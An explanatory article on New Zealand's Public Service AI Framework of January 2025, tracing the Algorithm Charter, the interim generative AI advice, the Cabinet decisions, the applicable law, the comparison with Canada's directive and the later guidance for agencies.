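# New Zealand's Public Service AI Framework (2025)

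## How New Zealand came to write AI rules for its public service, 2020 to 2024

The Public Service AI Framework is New Zealand's central, non-binding policy on how government agencies should use artificial intelligence. The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO), the official who leads digital policy and standards across government, issued it in January 2025. It contains a vision, five principles, a list of laws that already apply to AI and a set of central projects to help agencies. Much of the groundwork came earlier, as officials had been writing voluntary rules for algorithms since 2020 and for chatbots since 2023. In June 2024, ministers settled the general approach that the Framework follows.

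The public service consists of the departments and ministries that advise ministers and run services such as tax collection, welfare and prisons. Each has its own chief executive and decides which AI tools to use. Where a common approach would help, the Public Service Commissioner, who heads the service, can name one chief executive as "system leader" for all of them. The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) is the system leader for digital matters. According to the Public Service Commission's *System leader*, the role covers digital policy, standards, investment and assurance (checking that government's digital work delivers what it should). It applies to every department and to the major Crown agents, which are public bodies such as the accident insurer ACC. A system leader needs Cabinet's approval to make a standard compulsory. From 2020 to 2024 the GCDO was the chief executive of the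 Department of Internal Affairs; the role moved to the Public Service Commission in 2026.

The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) and Stats NZ were also involved. MBIE handles AI policy for the wider economy. Stats NZ, the national statistics office, leads on government data and was the first to act.

### The Algorithm Charter

In July 2020 the Minister of Statistics, James Shaw, launched the Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand (Aotearoa is the Māori name for the country). It was a response to a 2018 government report on how agencies were using algorithms. Signing is voluntary. Craig Jones of Stats NZ wrote in *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* that more than 20 agencies had already signed.

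An agency that signs the *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020), on data.govt.nz, makes six commitments:

- explain clearly how algorithms inform its decisions
- build a Māori perspective into their development and use, consistent with the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs
- consult the people whom the algorithms affect
- understand the limits of its data and manage bias
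- protect privacy, ethics and human rights through regular peer review
- keep humans in oversight, with a contact point for questions and a way to challenge decisions

The drafters left "algorithm" undefined because they reasoned that a very simple rule can do as much harm as a neural network if it decides something important. They used a risk matrix instead. An agency rates how likely an unintended bad outcome is (improbable, occasional or probable) and how serious it would be (low, moderate or high). The combined rating determines whether the agency "could", "should" or "must" apply the Charter. Without such a filter, the commitments would have covered every business rule in government, and the drafters thought compliance would have been impossible.

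The Charter came with a promise to review it after twelve months. The consultancy Taylor Fry interviewed 25 agencies and experts, surveyed other agencies, and delivered the *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021) in December 2021. By then the Charter had 27 signatories, including more than half of government departments. Nearly everyone supported it, but most agencies were unsure what complying with it meant.

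Agencies were confused about what counted as an algorithm. Some had no one who could measure bias, and many relied on the same small group of Māori data experts. They were working on these problems separately and shared little with each other. Their most substantial work had been to list their algorithms and rate the risks. The Ministry of Justice, for example, had listed its operational algorithms on its website, with the purpose, users and risk rating of each. Most agencies had yet to identify and manage bias in particular algorithms.

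Agencies had a low opinion of the matrix. Some found it too high-level, and some worried that it was easy to game because agencies rate themselves. Some believed that another agency had underestimated the risk of one of its key algorithms. No agency reported that the Charter had stifled innovation, but Taylor Fry attributed this partly to agencies having implemented so little of it. One sophisticated user of algorithms had held off signing the Charter because it feared the cost of compliance.

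Although the Charter's voluntary status was outside their remit, the reviewers concluded that such light regulation limited the assurance the Charter could give the public. They suggested that the government consider a public register of algorithms, updated every year, an oversight body, and a better risk tool. Some of the experts they interviewed also wanted non-binding audits.

Stats NZ delivered the risk tool first. It explained in *Is this algorithm harmful?* that it had sorted the review's 24 suggestions into three phases, starting with guidance, followed by transparency and engagement, and then oversight and governance. The first phase ended in December 2023 with the *Algorithm Impact Assessment toolkit*, which Frith Tweedie of the consultancy Simply Privacy designed. An agency planning an algorithm starts with a short threshold form. If it answers "yes" or "unsure" to any question,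 and the reviewer considers it necessary, the agency completes a much longer questionnaire on topics including governance, partnership with Māori, data, privacy, bias, procurement, security, community engagement and explainability. The agency then writes a report for its decision-makers with an overall risk rating and proposed controls.

This is far more informative than a square on a grid. But agencies still assess themselves and fill in the forms for internal use, so the toolkit does little about the complaint that ratings are easy to game. Outsiders have seen few results. *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, a later analysis by johnielb, sorted the review's suggestions into seven groups and judged two of them complete: the toolkit, and a forum where signatories compare notes. Two years after the toolkit came out, no agency had published an impact assessment.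 In December 2025 johnielb searched the websites of the 29 signatories and found only one self-reported, agency-wide list of algorithms, from the Ministry of Justice. That count, based on a keyword search, may be a little harsh, since Taylor Fry had noted in 2021 that the Police had released a commissioned stocktake.

### Generative AI and the interim advice of 2023

The Charter focused on algorithms that inform decisions about people, such as who gets a service. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or code from patterns in its training data, raised a different problem because any public servant with a browser could paste a confidential document into ChatGPT.

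On 24 July 2023, Cabinet directed MBIE to work with Internal Affairs, Stats NZ and others on a cross-agency AI programme and to report back by early 2024, according to the minute in MBIE's *Additional Item* (2023). Two days later the Public Service Commissioner, Peter Hughes, told agency heads by email that he was giving leadership of AI across the public service to Paul James, the GCDO. In *System leadership of artificial intelligence*, Hughes (2023) expected the role to have four duties, with "finer details" to follow. James would coordinate governance and set standards; steward the uptake of AI, starting with a picture of who was using it; support agencies, partly through a community of practice; and work with suppliers on protections. None of these duties gave him the power to approve or stop an agency's AI system.

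Interim advice came out the same day, according to the law firm Lane Neave's *DIA Guidance on using Generative AI in the Public Sector*. The system leaders for data, digital, procurement, privacy and cyber security wrote it together. Their *Initial advice on Generative Artificial Intelligence in the public service* (2023), on digital.govt.nz, "strongly" recommends that agencies not put data classified SENSITIVE or above into generative AI tools, or personal information into tools outside their own network.

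The softer recommendations were still fairly strict. Even inside its own network, an agency should avoid using personal data unless it had no workable substitute and had dealt with all the potential harms. It should keep out anything it would withhold under the Official Information Act 1982, which gives people access to government information. It should avoid generative AI for critical systems and public-facing channels. Every trial, however small, needed a privacy impact assessment with senior approval.

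The system leaders did not want a ban and said agencies should try the tools cautiously. They suggested using them to check job advertisements for bias or translate code between programming languages, but recommended that agencies block the tools on their networks until they had applied the advice. Blocking was probably the easiest step for an agency short of privacy and security staff. The system leaders also admitted that the independent assurance reports that cloud software buyers rely on were not yet well understood for generative AI, so each agency had to judge suppliers largely on its own.

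The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) first surveyed agencies about their use of AI in late 2023, sending the survey to 99 organisations and encouraging them to pass it on. According to the GCDO's *Full results* for that year, 35% of respondents described their agency's use of AI as "none", 48% as "emerging", 11% as "developing" and 6% as "mature". Nobody chose "advanced". Respondents expected use to grow quickly, with only 15% foreseeing none in about two years. 61% expected their organisation to invest less than NZ$100,000 a year in AI.

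These percentages probably describe people rather than agencies. According to official accounts, the survey covered "more than 50" organisations, but 81 responses listed efficiency as a benefit of AI, so some organisations may well have answered more than once.

When asked about risks, 72 respondents named ethics and bias, 70 privacy, 68 security and 63 staff skills. Only five mentioned false outputs, which is odd because the interim advice covered checking for them at length. Most respondents found that advice helpful, and many wanted the GCDO to also provide standards for AI use, training sessions, shared information and help with procurement. The interim advice had listed risks for agencies to assess but offered much less help with how to assess them or what to buy.

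### The Cabinet decision of June 2024

By the time the cross-agency programme reached ministers, the government had changed. Judith Collins, minister for science and technology and for digitising government, took a paper to the Cabinet Economic Policy Committee in June 2024. Her main worry was that New Zealand was using too little AI. In *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which MBIE published that July, she cited a survey of 200 senior business leaders in which 49% had not taken up AI or did not plan to. In another survey, over 66% of New Zealanders were extremely or very concerned about malicious use, lack of regulation and unintended harm. Collins saw this mistrust, along with uncertainty about future regulation, as holding the country back.

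She responded by stating clearly that regulation would be "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based". She argued that privacy, consumer and human rights law already applied to AI because Parliament had written it as general principles not tied to any one technology. Rules aimed at predicted uses or speculative harms could be too broad and hurt productivity. If a problem emerged, the government could amend those laws or use guidance, industry codes, technical standards and audits before considering a standalone AI Act.

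On 26 June the committee agreed to most of this, in slightly more restrained language. The minute that MBIE released with the paper includes "proportionate and risk-based" but not "light-touch", which appeared in Collins's summary but not in her formal recommendations. The committee also agreed that agencies "should be encouraged to adopt AI for its benefits, while managing the risks", and noted the GCDO's role in speeding up responsible use. The paper provided no new money, and further work would depend on what agencies could afford.

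The Privacy Commissioner agreed that the country did not yet need a law specific to AI. But he told officials that organisations were making decisions about AI without clear guidance and that the proposed programme would take too long. He wanted quick answers on how existing law applies to AI, since these would show whether the law needed strengthening. This is a fair challenge to the whole approach, because relying on existing law works only if agencies know what it requires of them. The committee added a point to its minute noting his concerns and saying that agencies "may consider" the question.

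Ministers also agreed to promote the OECD AI Principles as "a key direction" for the country. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and New Zealand had already adhered to its principles. They date from May 2019, and member governments last revised them in May 2024, partly to take account of generative AI. The OECD counts 47 adherents. The principles have no enforcement mechanism, though adherents face strong expectations to carry them out. In brief, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has these five:

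- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet and help to reduce inequality.
- Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: those who build or run AI should respect these throughout a system's life and keep it under human oversight.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with AI and have enough information to challenge a result that harms them.
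- Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override or retire one that misbehaves.
- Accountability: those who build or run a system should answer for how it works, keep it traceable and manage its risks.

The international text overlaps a good deal with the Algorithm Charter. The clearest difference is that it does not cover the Treaty of Waitangi, which was the subject of a commitment in the Charter and a chapter in the interim advice. Collins's paper acknowledged only that the Crown "may have" Treaty obligations arising from AI.

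### What agencies reported in 2024

The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) ran a second survey in 2024, this time asking for specific uses of AI. According to the GCDO's *Full results* for that year, 37 of the 50 agencies surveyed reported at least one use, and together they reported 108. The results cover "current and planned" use, and the GCDO's page about its own role describes the survey as being about "ideas" for use cases, so some of the 37 may have had only plans. *New Zealand unveils safe AI use guidelines for public sector*, in the trade publication HRD, dates the figures to July 2024 and goes slightly too far in describing the 37 as organisations that were using AI. Some of the other 13 agencies may not have replied.

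Most of the uses were internal and fairly modest. Agencies reported chatbots that help staff find guidance, tools for drafting documents and summarising meetings, and automatic transcription of calls and hearings. Some uses were more specialised, including fraud detection and the analysis of retinal scans. A smaller group served the public directly, such as chat-based search on government websites and forms that route requests to the right place.

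Agencies named the barriers almost equally often. Skills came first with 22 responses, followed by policies and guidance, privacy, and security with 21 each. Technical barriers had 19, cost 18, and understanding and support 17. Ethics and bias dropped from the top of the list, but the two surveys used different questions, so this does not show that agencies had stopped worrying about it. The demand for guidance is easier to interpret because it appears in both years. A year after the interim advice, agencies still named policies and guidance about as often as any other barrier.

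## What the January 2025 framework says and what force it has

Paul James, the GCDO, announced the Framework on 30 January 2025 in a press release, the Department of Internal Affairs' *Public Service AI Framework* (2025). A summary by the law firm Russell McVeagh, *Release of public sector AI framework*, gives the date as 29 January, so the document may have gone online a day earlier. The core of the Framework is a single slide, the New Zealand Government's *Public Service Artificial Intelligence Framework*. A longer web page, the New Zealand Government's *Public Service AI Framework*, rewrites the slide's bullet points as full sentences and contains most of the detail.

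The framework's vision is for agencies to "adopt AI responsibly" to modernise public services and get better outcomes for New Zealanders. The intended outcome is that the public service "models best practice in AI use" for the rest of the country and supports New Zealand's standing abroad as a trusted partner.

The Framework applies to all forms of AI in public services. It uses the OECD's definition of AI as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That covers both a fraud-detection model and a tool for summarising meetings. The earlier Algorithm Charter left the technology undefined and sorted systems by risk. The Framework has no risk levels, so each agency has to work out how much care a system needs.

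### The five principles

Under the five principles, agencies should do roughly the following:

- Inclusive, sustainable development: use AI for innovation, efficiency and resilience, while reducing inequality, protecting the natural environment and dealing with unequal access to technology.
- Human-centred values: respect the rule of law, democratic values, and human and labour rights (including privacy and non-discrimination), and keep humans in oversight throughout a system's life.
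- Transparency and explainability: tell the public when they use AI, how it was developed and how it affects outcomes, and help the people affected to understand how a system reached its result.
- Safety and security: design security in from the start, keep data traceable, and manage the risks of misuse as well as normal use, including when buying tools.
- Accountability: have people with enough authority and skill oversee AI at every stage, backed by reporting, audits or independent reviews, and keep the agency's own knowledge up to date.

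The framework's headings and much of its text are close to the OECD's. The additions mostly reflect the government's role as an employer and provider of services. The clearest is that public servants "have the right to be consulted" on changes to their work and working arrangements, whereas the OECD refers to labour rights only in general terms. The emphasis on efficiency also fits the government's wish in 2024 for wider use of AI.

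The Framework leaves out some of the OECD's content. The OECD wants people to have enough information to challenge a result that harms them, but the New Zealand principle only covers understanding the result. The Algorithm Charter had included a way to challenge decisions, so the Framework is weaker on this point than both earlier texts. The OECD also wants people to be able to override or retire a system that misbehaves, and the New Zealand text has nothing as specific.

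The transparency principle is also qualified. Agencies should disclose how AI affects outcomes "as relevant and appropriate according to the given use case", and the Framework does not explain when disclosure would be inappropriate. *Govt releases Kiwi public sector AI guidance* (Wright, 2025), a report on the launch, omits this qualification and states that agencies "must" disclose these effects, although the Framework uses "should".

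The Treaty of Waitangi is not part of any principle. The slide puts it under "policy context", with a short note about public service commitments and Māori views on ethics, bias and data. The web page lists it first among laws and other obligations. The Charter, by comparison, devoted a whole commitment to building a Māori perspective into algorithms.

### The six pillars and the first reactions

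The principles are for agencies, while the six "pillars" describe the GCDO's own work:

- governance: transparency and human accountability
- guardrails: safe and responsible use
- capability: knowledge and skills
- innovation: ways to test AI safely
- social licence: trust among the public and public servants
- global voice: New Zealand's reputation as a partner on AI

On the slide, the aim of social licence was to "understand how to build public trust", but on the web page it is to "ensure" that New Zealanders and public servants have trust and confidence in the government's use of AI. The new aim is much harder to achieve, and the page has no measure of success for it.

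Early criticism was mostly about the slide. In *Govt's plan on a page for public sector AI*, ITP, the professional body for IT workers, called it a plan on a page with "a dearth of supporting information". ITP quoted Frith Tweedie, who had designed the government's Algorithm Impact Assessment toolkit. Tweedie was glad the Framework had arrived but found it "sorely lacking in much-needed detail". She asked what adopting AI "responsibly" meant in this context, and whether "safe" referred to existential harms, discrimination or something else. She also thought leaving out AI literacy was a serious oversight, since agencies had named skills as their biggest barrier.

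The point about literacy is only partly right, because the slide includes building AI capability, though with very little detail on how to do it. The complaint about vagueness is stronger. For example, agencies are meant to "transition equitably", but the slide doesn't specify from what to what. Global Government Forum's *New Zealand government forges path to responsible AI with new framework* (2025) took this to mean replacing legacy systems, but it could just as easily refer to workers whose jobs change.

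The web page fixes some of this by dropping the phrase about transition, spelling out each principle and suggesting that agencies use the Framework to write their own policies, train staff and evaluate projects. Some of this text was probably online from the start, since ITP's article quotes sentences that also appear on the page. The page still doesn't define "responsibly" or "safe". More practical advice came within days, in the generative AI guidance of February 2025.

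The government does not seem to have revised the framework's substance since January 2025. An early copy of the web page describes the national AI strategy as "currently in development". A June 2026 copy of the New Zealand Government's *Public Service AI Framework* gives the strategy's launch date of July 2025 and a new contact address at the Government Digital Delivery Agency, but one line still describes MBIE as compiling the strategy. The vision, the principles' headings and the pillars are the same in both copies.

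### What binds agencies instead

Both copies of the web page state that the Framework is "not binding". Agencies "are encouraged to align" with it, but it has no deadlines or penalties, and they do not have to report whether they follow it. The GCDO does maintain some compulsory standards. *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, 2026) gives the example of the Government Web Standards, which Cabinet has made mandatory. A department therefore has to make its website accessible but does not have to follow the AI principles. It also has to meet the government's security requirements, which cover any AI system it buys or builds.

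The Framework relies on existing law for the rest. Besides the Treaty, the web page lists seven acts. Two deal with human rights, and the others cover official information, privacy, public records, copyright and the public service. Bocacao and colleagues at Victoria University of Wellington argue that these older laws already set adequate minimum standards for government AI, and that agencies mainly need clearer and less fragmented guidance. They consider the Official Information Act the most significant constraint.

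The *Official Information Act 1982* contains two relevant rights. Suppose an agency rejects someone's grant application after an AI tool has summarised the file. Under section 22, the applicant can ask for any document containing the rules or guidelines the agency uses for such decisions. Under section 23, they can ask for a written statement of the agency's findings on the important facts, a reference to the information behind those findings, and the reasons for the decision. There are exceptions, for instance for security and for some opinions that people supplied in confidence.

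In February 2026 the Ombudsman's office, which investigates complaints about public agencies, explained how it thought these rights apply to AI. The Office of the Ombudsman's *The OIA and algorithm-based decision-making* (2026) was a reply to questions from Johniel Bocacao, the first of the three Victoria University authors. Under section 22, an agency may need a clear record of the parameters or instructions it gave the AI, which it can hand over on request. Under section 23, it has to give the reasons it actually had when it made the decision and cannot reconstruct them later. If AI picked out the important facts from a large file, the agency should have a record of those facts and of the information the AI considered. If an official used AI to help make a decision, the agency would probably have to explain what part the AI played.

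The letter is general advice and does not rule on an actual case. Bocacao and colleagues draw the firmer conclusion that an agency breaks the Act by using AI that cannot faithfully explain decisions with a personal impact. If they are right, an agency probably could not leave a grant decision entirely to a large language model, because the model's explanation may not match what produced its answer. The Act seems to constrain agencies less when an official makes the final decision, because the official can give honest reasons without knowing how much an AI summary influenced the decision.

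People also have to ask for this information, and the Act does not require an agency to tell them in advance that it is using AI. An Ombudsman can compel an agency to produce evidence, but an investigation results in an opinion, for example that a decision was unreasonable or wrong.

AI is also making the official information system harder to run. On 7 October 2026 the Ombudsman published three guides, for requesters, complainants and agencies. The announcement, the Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026), concerns the use of AI to write and answer requests rather than AI decisions more broadly. Chief Ombudsman John Allen said a significant increase in people using AI to write requests was "putting pressure on the entire official information system". Central government agencies, excluding Police and Defence, had completed over 87,000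 requests in the previous financial year. Allen advised requesters to be clear and concise, and warned that agencies might delay or refuse very large requests. Agencies can use AI to find relevant material and suggest redactions, but they remain accountable for the decision on each request.

The Privacy Act 2020 covers personal information that goes into and comes out of an AI system. Bocacao and colleagues point out that a prediction about a person counts as personal information. If an agency's model rates someone as likely to miss appointments, that person can ask to see and correct the rating. The agency must check that the information is accurate before using it, keep it secure and, with some exceptions, use it only for the purpose it was collected for. The purpose rule could prevent an agency from training a model on old case files, or from giving them to a supplier that would reuse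 them. The Privacy Commissioner can issue binding codes for particular kinds of information, and has done so for health.

Under the Public Records Act 2005, agencies must create and maintain full and accurate records of their affairs, and they cannot dispose of public records without the Chief Archivist's authority. Archives New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and public and local authority records* (2023) explains that AI outputs are also public records, and that agencies should document their use of AI and its effect on their information.

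This Act supports the other two, because an agency that kept no record of what an AI system did will struggle to explain a decision later. Many agencies already keep poor records. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand's *NZ government agencies urged to adopt AI to fix records gap*, the Chief Archivist's report for 2023/24 put two-thirds of surveyed agencies at an early stage of maturity, and only seven reached compliance levels of 50% or more. This weakens the argument that existing law is enough, because even if the duties are well designed, agencies were failing to meet them before AI added to the work.

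### Decisions that need a law before a computer can make them

Some decisions need explicit legislation before an agency can automate them. Parliament often gives a power to a particular person, such as a department's chief executive or someone with a certain qualification. If software makes the decision alone, that person has not exercised the power, so the law has to treat the software's action as theirs.

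Several statutes have provisions on "automated electronic systems" that let a system make decisions assigned to a named person. Bocacao and colleagues describe the usual pattern, in which the law identifies the powers a system may exercise and requires the system to be reasonably reliable. The agency must consult the Privacy Commissioner and keep a human alternative available. The system's decision then has the same legal effect as the named person's, but people can replace it if it is clearly wrong.

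The accident insurer ACC is well known for automating decisions but has no such provision, because its law gives most decisions to "the Corporation" rather than to a named official. It may still need one to automate decisions that qualified assessors must make, such as what rehabilitation support someone needs. Whether an agency needs legislation therefore depends on how Parliament worded the power, and not directly on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Legislation also matters much less if a person makes the final decision, however heavily they rely on AI.

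### The comparison with Canada

Canada has binding rules for government systems that make decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies when a system makes, or helps an official make, a decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The department first completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score places the system at one of four levels, from little or no impact (level I) to very high and often irreversible impact (level IV). The department must publish the result before it starts using the system.

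The duties increase with the level. At the two lower levels, the system can decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and the department must either consult at least two experts or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The head of the department must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system. Departments must also tell people about any options for challenging a decision. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on departments that do not comply.

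Canada's rules apply more narrowly than New Zealand's principles. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. It also excludes national security systems, tools for drafting documents, and chatbots that point people to government websites. Most of the uses New Zealand agencies reported in 2024 would probably be exempt, but a tool that summarises a client's information for an official deciding on eligibility would be covered.

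Departments were slow to comply even though the rules were binding. Before the 2023 amendments, The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reported that departments had put only two tools through the required assessment. An internal review had also found the directive too narrow because it covered only decisions about members of the public. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the 2023 amendments extended it to internal services and required departments to publish the findings of expert reviews before launch. *SCITUS* (2026) adds that existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

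Canada's published assessments have still been useful to outsiders. In a 2024 report excerpted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the World Privacy Forum interviewed an immigration lawyer who reads them to understand how algorithms affect decisions about clients. Lawyers in New Zealand cannot do this because agencies have not published assessments under the voluntary toolkit. They can request information under the Official Information Act, but they may first need to know or suspect that an agency is using an algorithm.

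The case for voluntary principles is therefore fairly good for drafting tools and meeting summaries, which Canada's directive also leaves out. It is weaker for decisions about people, where New Zealand has had voluntary commitments since 2020 and the public has seen little of the results. A compulsory rule might not need a new AI Act, because the GCDO can make a standard mandatory with Cabinet's approval.

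## The generative AI guidance of February 2025 and how agencies have used it

The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service* (2025) covers only generative AI (GenAI), is about 40 pages long, and updates the interim advice of July 2023. According to FBTech's *Public Service Safely Adopting AI* (2025), Judith Collins expected the guidance to enable "safe and responsible uptake", with shorter waiting times and lower costs.

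The first part, "GenAI foundations", covers an agency's internal work: governance, security, buying tools, training staff, checking for false information and deciding who is accountable. The second part, on the customer's experience of government, covers openness about AI, fairness, access for disabled people, privacy, and the interests of Māori, Pacific peoples and ethnic communities. Most topics end with a short scenario. In one, a mother who uses a screen reader sorts out a problem through a government chatbot one evening, without having to disclose her impairment.

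Much of the advice depends on whether a tool is "public" or "enterprise". Anyone can use a public AI tool, usually through a website, but users don't control its settings or what happens to the information they enter. An organisation runs an enterprise tool for its own staff and can manage the settings and the data. The distinction is about control over information, since the same model can power both kinds of tool.

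### What agencies should do

Agencies do not have to follow the guidance, though some of it points to rules that do bind them. In summary, they should:

- name a senior official, such as the chief digital officer or chief risk officer, to lead the adoption of GenAI and set the agency's rules
- assess the risks of each use, oversee higher-risk uses more closely, and do a privacy impact assessment for any test or use
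- certify and accredit each system under the New Zealand Information Security Manual before staff get access, and block unapproved tools as needed
- involve a person with enough authority and skill when using GenAI for decisions
- publish an up-to-date register of all GenAI uses, with reasonable exceptions such as classified work
- put information into a public tool only if it is already public or the agency could acceptably make it public
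- check outputs against trusted sources and never treat them as authoritative
- engage with Māori when a use involves Māori data

The guidance also fills a gap in the Framework, because agencies' policies should explain how people can challenge outcomes that involve GenAI.

The advice on personal information is inconsistent. In one scenario, an official learns that they "must not" enter personal information into a public tool, but the main text only calls for a robust risk assessment when an agency is considering it. Since the 2023 advice strongly recommended against the practice, a reader who skipped the scenarios could reasonably think that the GCDO had relaxed the rule.

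### An example: deciding whom to support

In the fairness scenario, an official uses GenAI to find information for decisions "about who to prioritise for support". The scenario covers only checking the information, but other parts of the guidance cover what it leaves out. For example, an agency might run a home insulation scheme without enough money to help every eligible family.

Before starting, the agency should assess the risks and do a privacy impact assessment. The Government Chief Digital Officer also suggests an AI impact assessment for "a significant piece of work", which this probably is. These are recommendations, but the Privacy Act legally requires the agency to have a lawful and necessary purpose for any personal information it collects.

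The official then chooses a tool. Because the families' files may contain details of their health and income, the agency should use an enterprise tool it has accredited rather than a public chatbot. Binding rules matter more at this step, since the government's security requirements and the Privacy Act's limits on reusing information both apply.

If the tool summarises which families suffer most from damp housing, the official should ask an expert "and/or" members of the community whether the summary is correct and unbiased, then compare it with authoritative sources. The "and/or" allows an official to ask one expert and nobody from the community. The Privacy Act's accuracy rule and the ban on unlawful discrimination also apply, but the law is less specific about how to meet them. Bocacao (2026), in *Unified Guidance Is All You Need*, compared government guidance with the law and found no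 explicit general duty to engage communities and no legal threshold for whether data is good enough.

In the scenario, the official concludes that the sources are accurate and balanced, and goes ahead while testing the outputs. The list could still be unfair even if the sources are accurate. If some families rarely see a doctor, medical records will understate how ill their homes make them, and an accurate summary of those records would place them too low on the list.

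Next, someone decides which families get help. The guidance calls for a human decision-maker who can explain what influenced the decision. The legal requirements depend partly on what the tool did. Bocacao and colleagues treat a tool that collates evidence for an official as administrative. If the official asks it to rank the families, the tool produces its own conclusions about them. The researchers think no mainstream GenAI tool can then give the faithful reasons that the Official Information Act may require.

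The right to reasons also depends on whether the decision is about individuals. A family that the agency turns down can ask for the reasons. If the agency puts one region ahead of another, a family in the lower-priority region cannot use that right, because the decision does not single them out. They would have to make an ordinary information request, which the agency has more grounds to refuse.

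Afterwards, the official should enter the use in the agency's public register and note what data went in and what the outputs were for. The agency has to keep records under the Public Records Act, but it has no legal duty to publish a register.

Officials have since drafted a stricter rule. The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a template for agencies to adapt, says enterprise AI "should not play a significant role" in decisions that might negatively affect an individual, such as evaluating applications for services. Families who miss out on insulation are worse off, so an agency that copied this wording might have to limit the tool to background research.

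### Māori data

Māori data includes information about Māori people and their lands, language, culture and knowledge. Under the guidance, agencies should consider how a use of generative AI could affect Māori and whether the data is tapu (sacred or restricted) or noa (free from restriction). They should look for opportunities to engage regularly and, "where sensible", share decision-making with iwi (tribes). Officials who are unsure about putting Māori data into a public tool should consider not doing so.

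Enterprise tools give agencies more control, but the supplier may store or process the data in another country, under that country's laws. Health New Zealand, for example, has disclosed that Heidi, a tool that writes clinical notes, uses a model hosted in Sydney. The supplier has committed to moving the model to New Zealand as infrastructure becomes available.

Māori data experts have proposed much stronger rules. As Bocacao and colleagues explain, the expert network Te Mana Raraunga published principles in 2018 that include a Māori right to control Māori data. Te Kāhui Raraunga, directed by a group of iwi leaders, wrote a data governance model for the public service in 2023 and extended it to AI in 2025. One of the model's values is to put iwi Māori data "in iwi Māori hands".

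The GCDO lists the 2023 model as recommended reading, but the model gives Māori much more control than the guidance does. Under the guidance, the agency normally makes the decision and engages with Māori about it. The Privacy Act does not resolve this difference because it protects individuals, and much Māori data concerns a whole community.

### The case for a single manual

In their March 2026 paper, Bocacao and colleagues call the GenAI advice useful but poorly connected to the other rules. (Bocacao works at ACC, which the paper often cites as a good example.) They point out that the guidance refers to the OECD's principles instead of the Framework's, which makes the two documents harder to read together. Each topic does open with a list of OECD principles, but the guidance is organised by practical topics such as security and procurement, and the two sets of principles are so similar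 that changing the labels would achieve little. The main loss is that the guidance has no equivalent of the Framework's right for public servants to be consulted on changes to their work.

Their complaint about the law is stronger. The guidance names the Privacy Act once, to confirm that it applies to GenAI. It does not name the Human Rights Act or the Treaty of Waitangi, and it mentions the Official Information Act only as a source of requests that AI could help answer. The Framework, which agencies should read alongside the guidance, mentions all of these. But neither document explains what an official must do to give proper reasons for a decision that involved AI.

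The researchers' claim that the guidance treats bias as something to fix only through procedures is slightly overstated. The guidance also covers training data, including the need to consider disabled people's experiences.

The guidance overlaps with the Algorithm Charter, so an agency that has signed the Charter and uses GenAI in decisions about people may have to work through both. The GCDO links to the Charter and its impact assessment toolkit but does not clearly explain how the assessments fit together. The Ministry for Regulation added separate advice for regulators in May 2026, according to CADE's *New Zealand issues AI guidance for regulators*.

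Bocacao and colleagues want a single New Zealand Artificial Intelligence Manual, modelled on the Information Security Manual. Some of its technical controls would be compulsory and others recommended, and an agency that skipped a recommended control would have to document and accept the remaining risk. The manual would cover older algorithms as well as generative AI. It would group systems by how agencies can test them and by whether they make decisions about individuals, produce research or help with administration.

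The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) uses simple rules to sort accident descriptions and a statistical model to choose which claims to accept immediately. Staff can test the model on past claims it has not seen and compare its accuracy by sex and age. ACC probably also uses GenAI to transcribe phone calls, and testing the transcription relies much more on people judging sample outputs.

The researchers would keep a streamlined version of the guidance alongside the manual, organised around the Framework's principles. The manual would help agencies that want to do the right thing but cannot work out which document to follow, though it would do less about agencies that keep their assessments private, unless Cabinet made publication compulsory.

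The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) was unavailable for comment when the researchers asked. The current web version of the GCDO's *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service* has the same two parts and still uses the OECD principles. The policy template is closer to what the researchers want because it follows the Framework's principles and names the Treaty and all seven acts the Framework lists.

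### Agencies' own policies and registers

The template is part of the Public Service AI Toolkit, a collection of optional resources for agencies. The Government Chief Digital Officer's *About the AI Toolkit* lists only one other item so far, advice on keeping records. Besides the rule on decisions, the template requires staff to review all AI output and to label work in which AI played a material part.

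Some agencies wrote their own policies much earlier. Bocacao and colleagues report that ACC's dates from August 2023, just after the interim advice. It bars staff from using GenAI for client care, for decisions about resources, or with personal, health or confidential information. The Police policy of September 2025 requires labels on GenAI material and logs for audits. It prohibits AI use in court and any GenAI process without a human involved. A senior manager must sign off on urgent unapproved uses.

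Pennington (2026), in *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology*, reported that Police also broke their own safeguards several times while using GenAI in investigations in 2024 and 2025. Some of these breaches may predate the September 2025 policy. Staff had a practical reason to use unapproved workarounds, since AI could translate phone and online messages very quickly. Police responded that they continually assess how to use new technology lawfully and securely.

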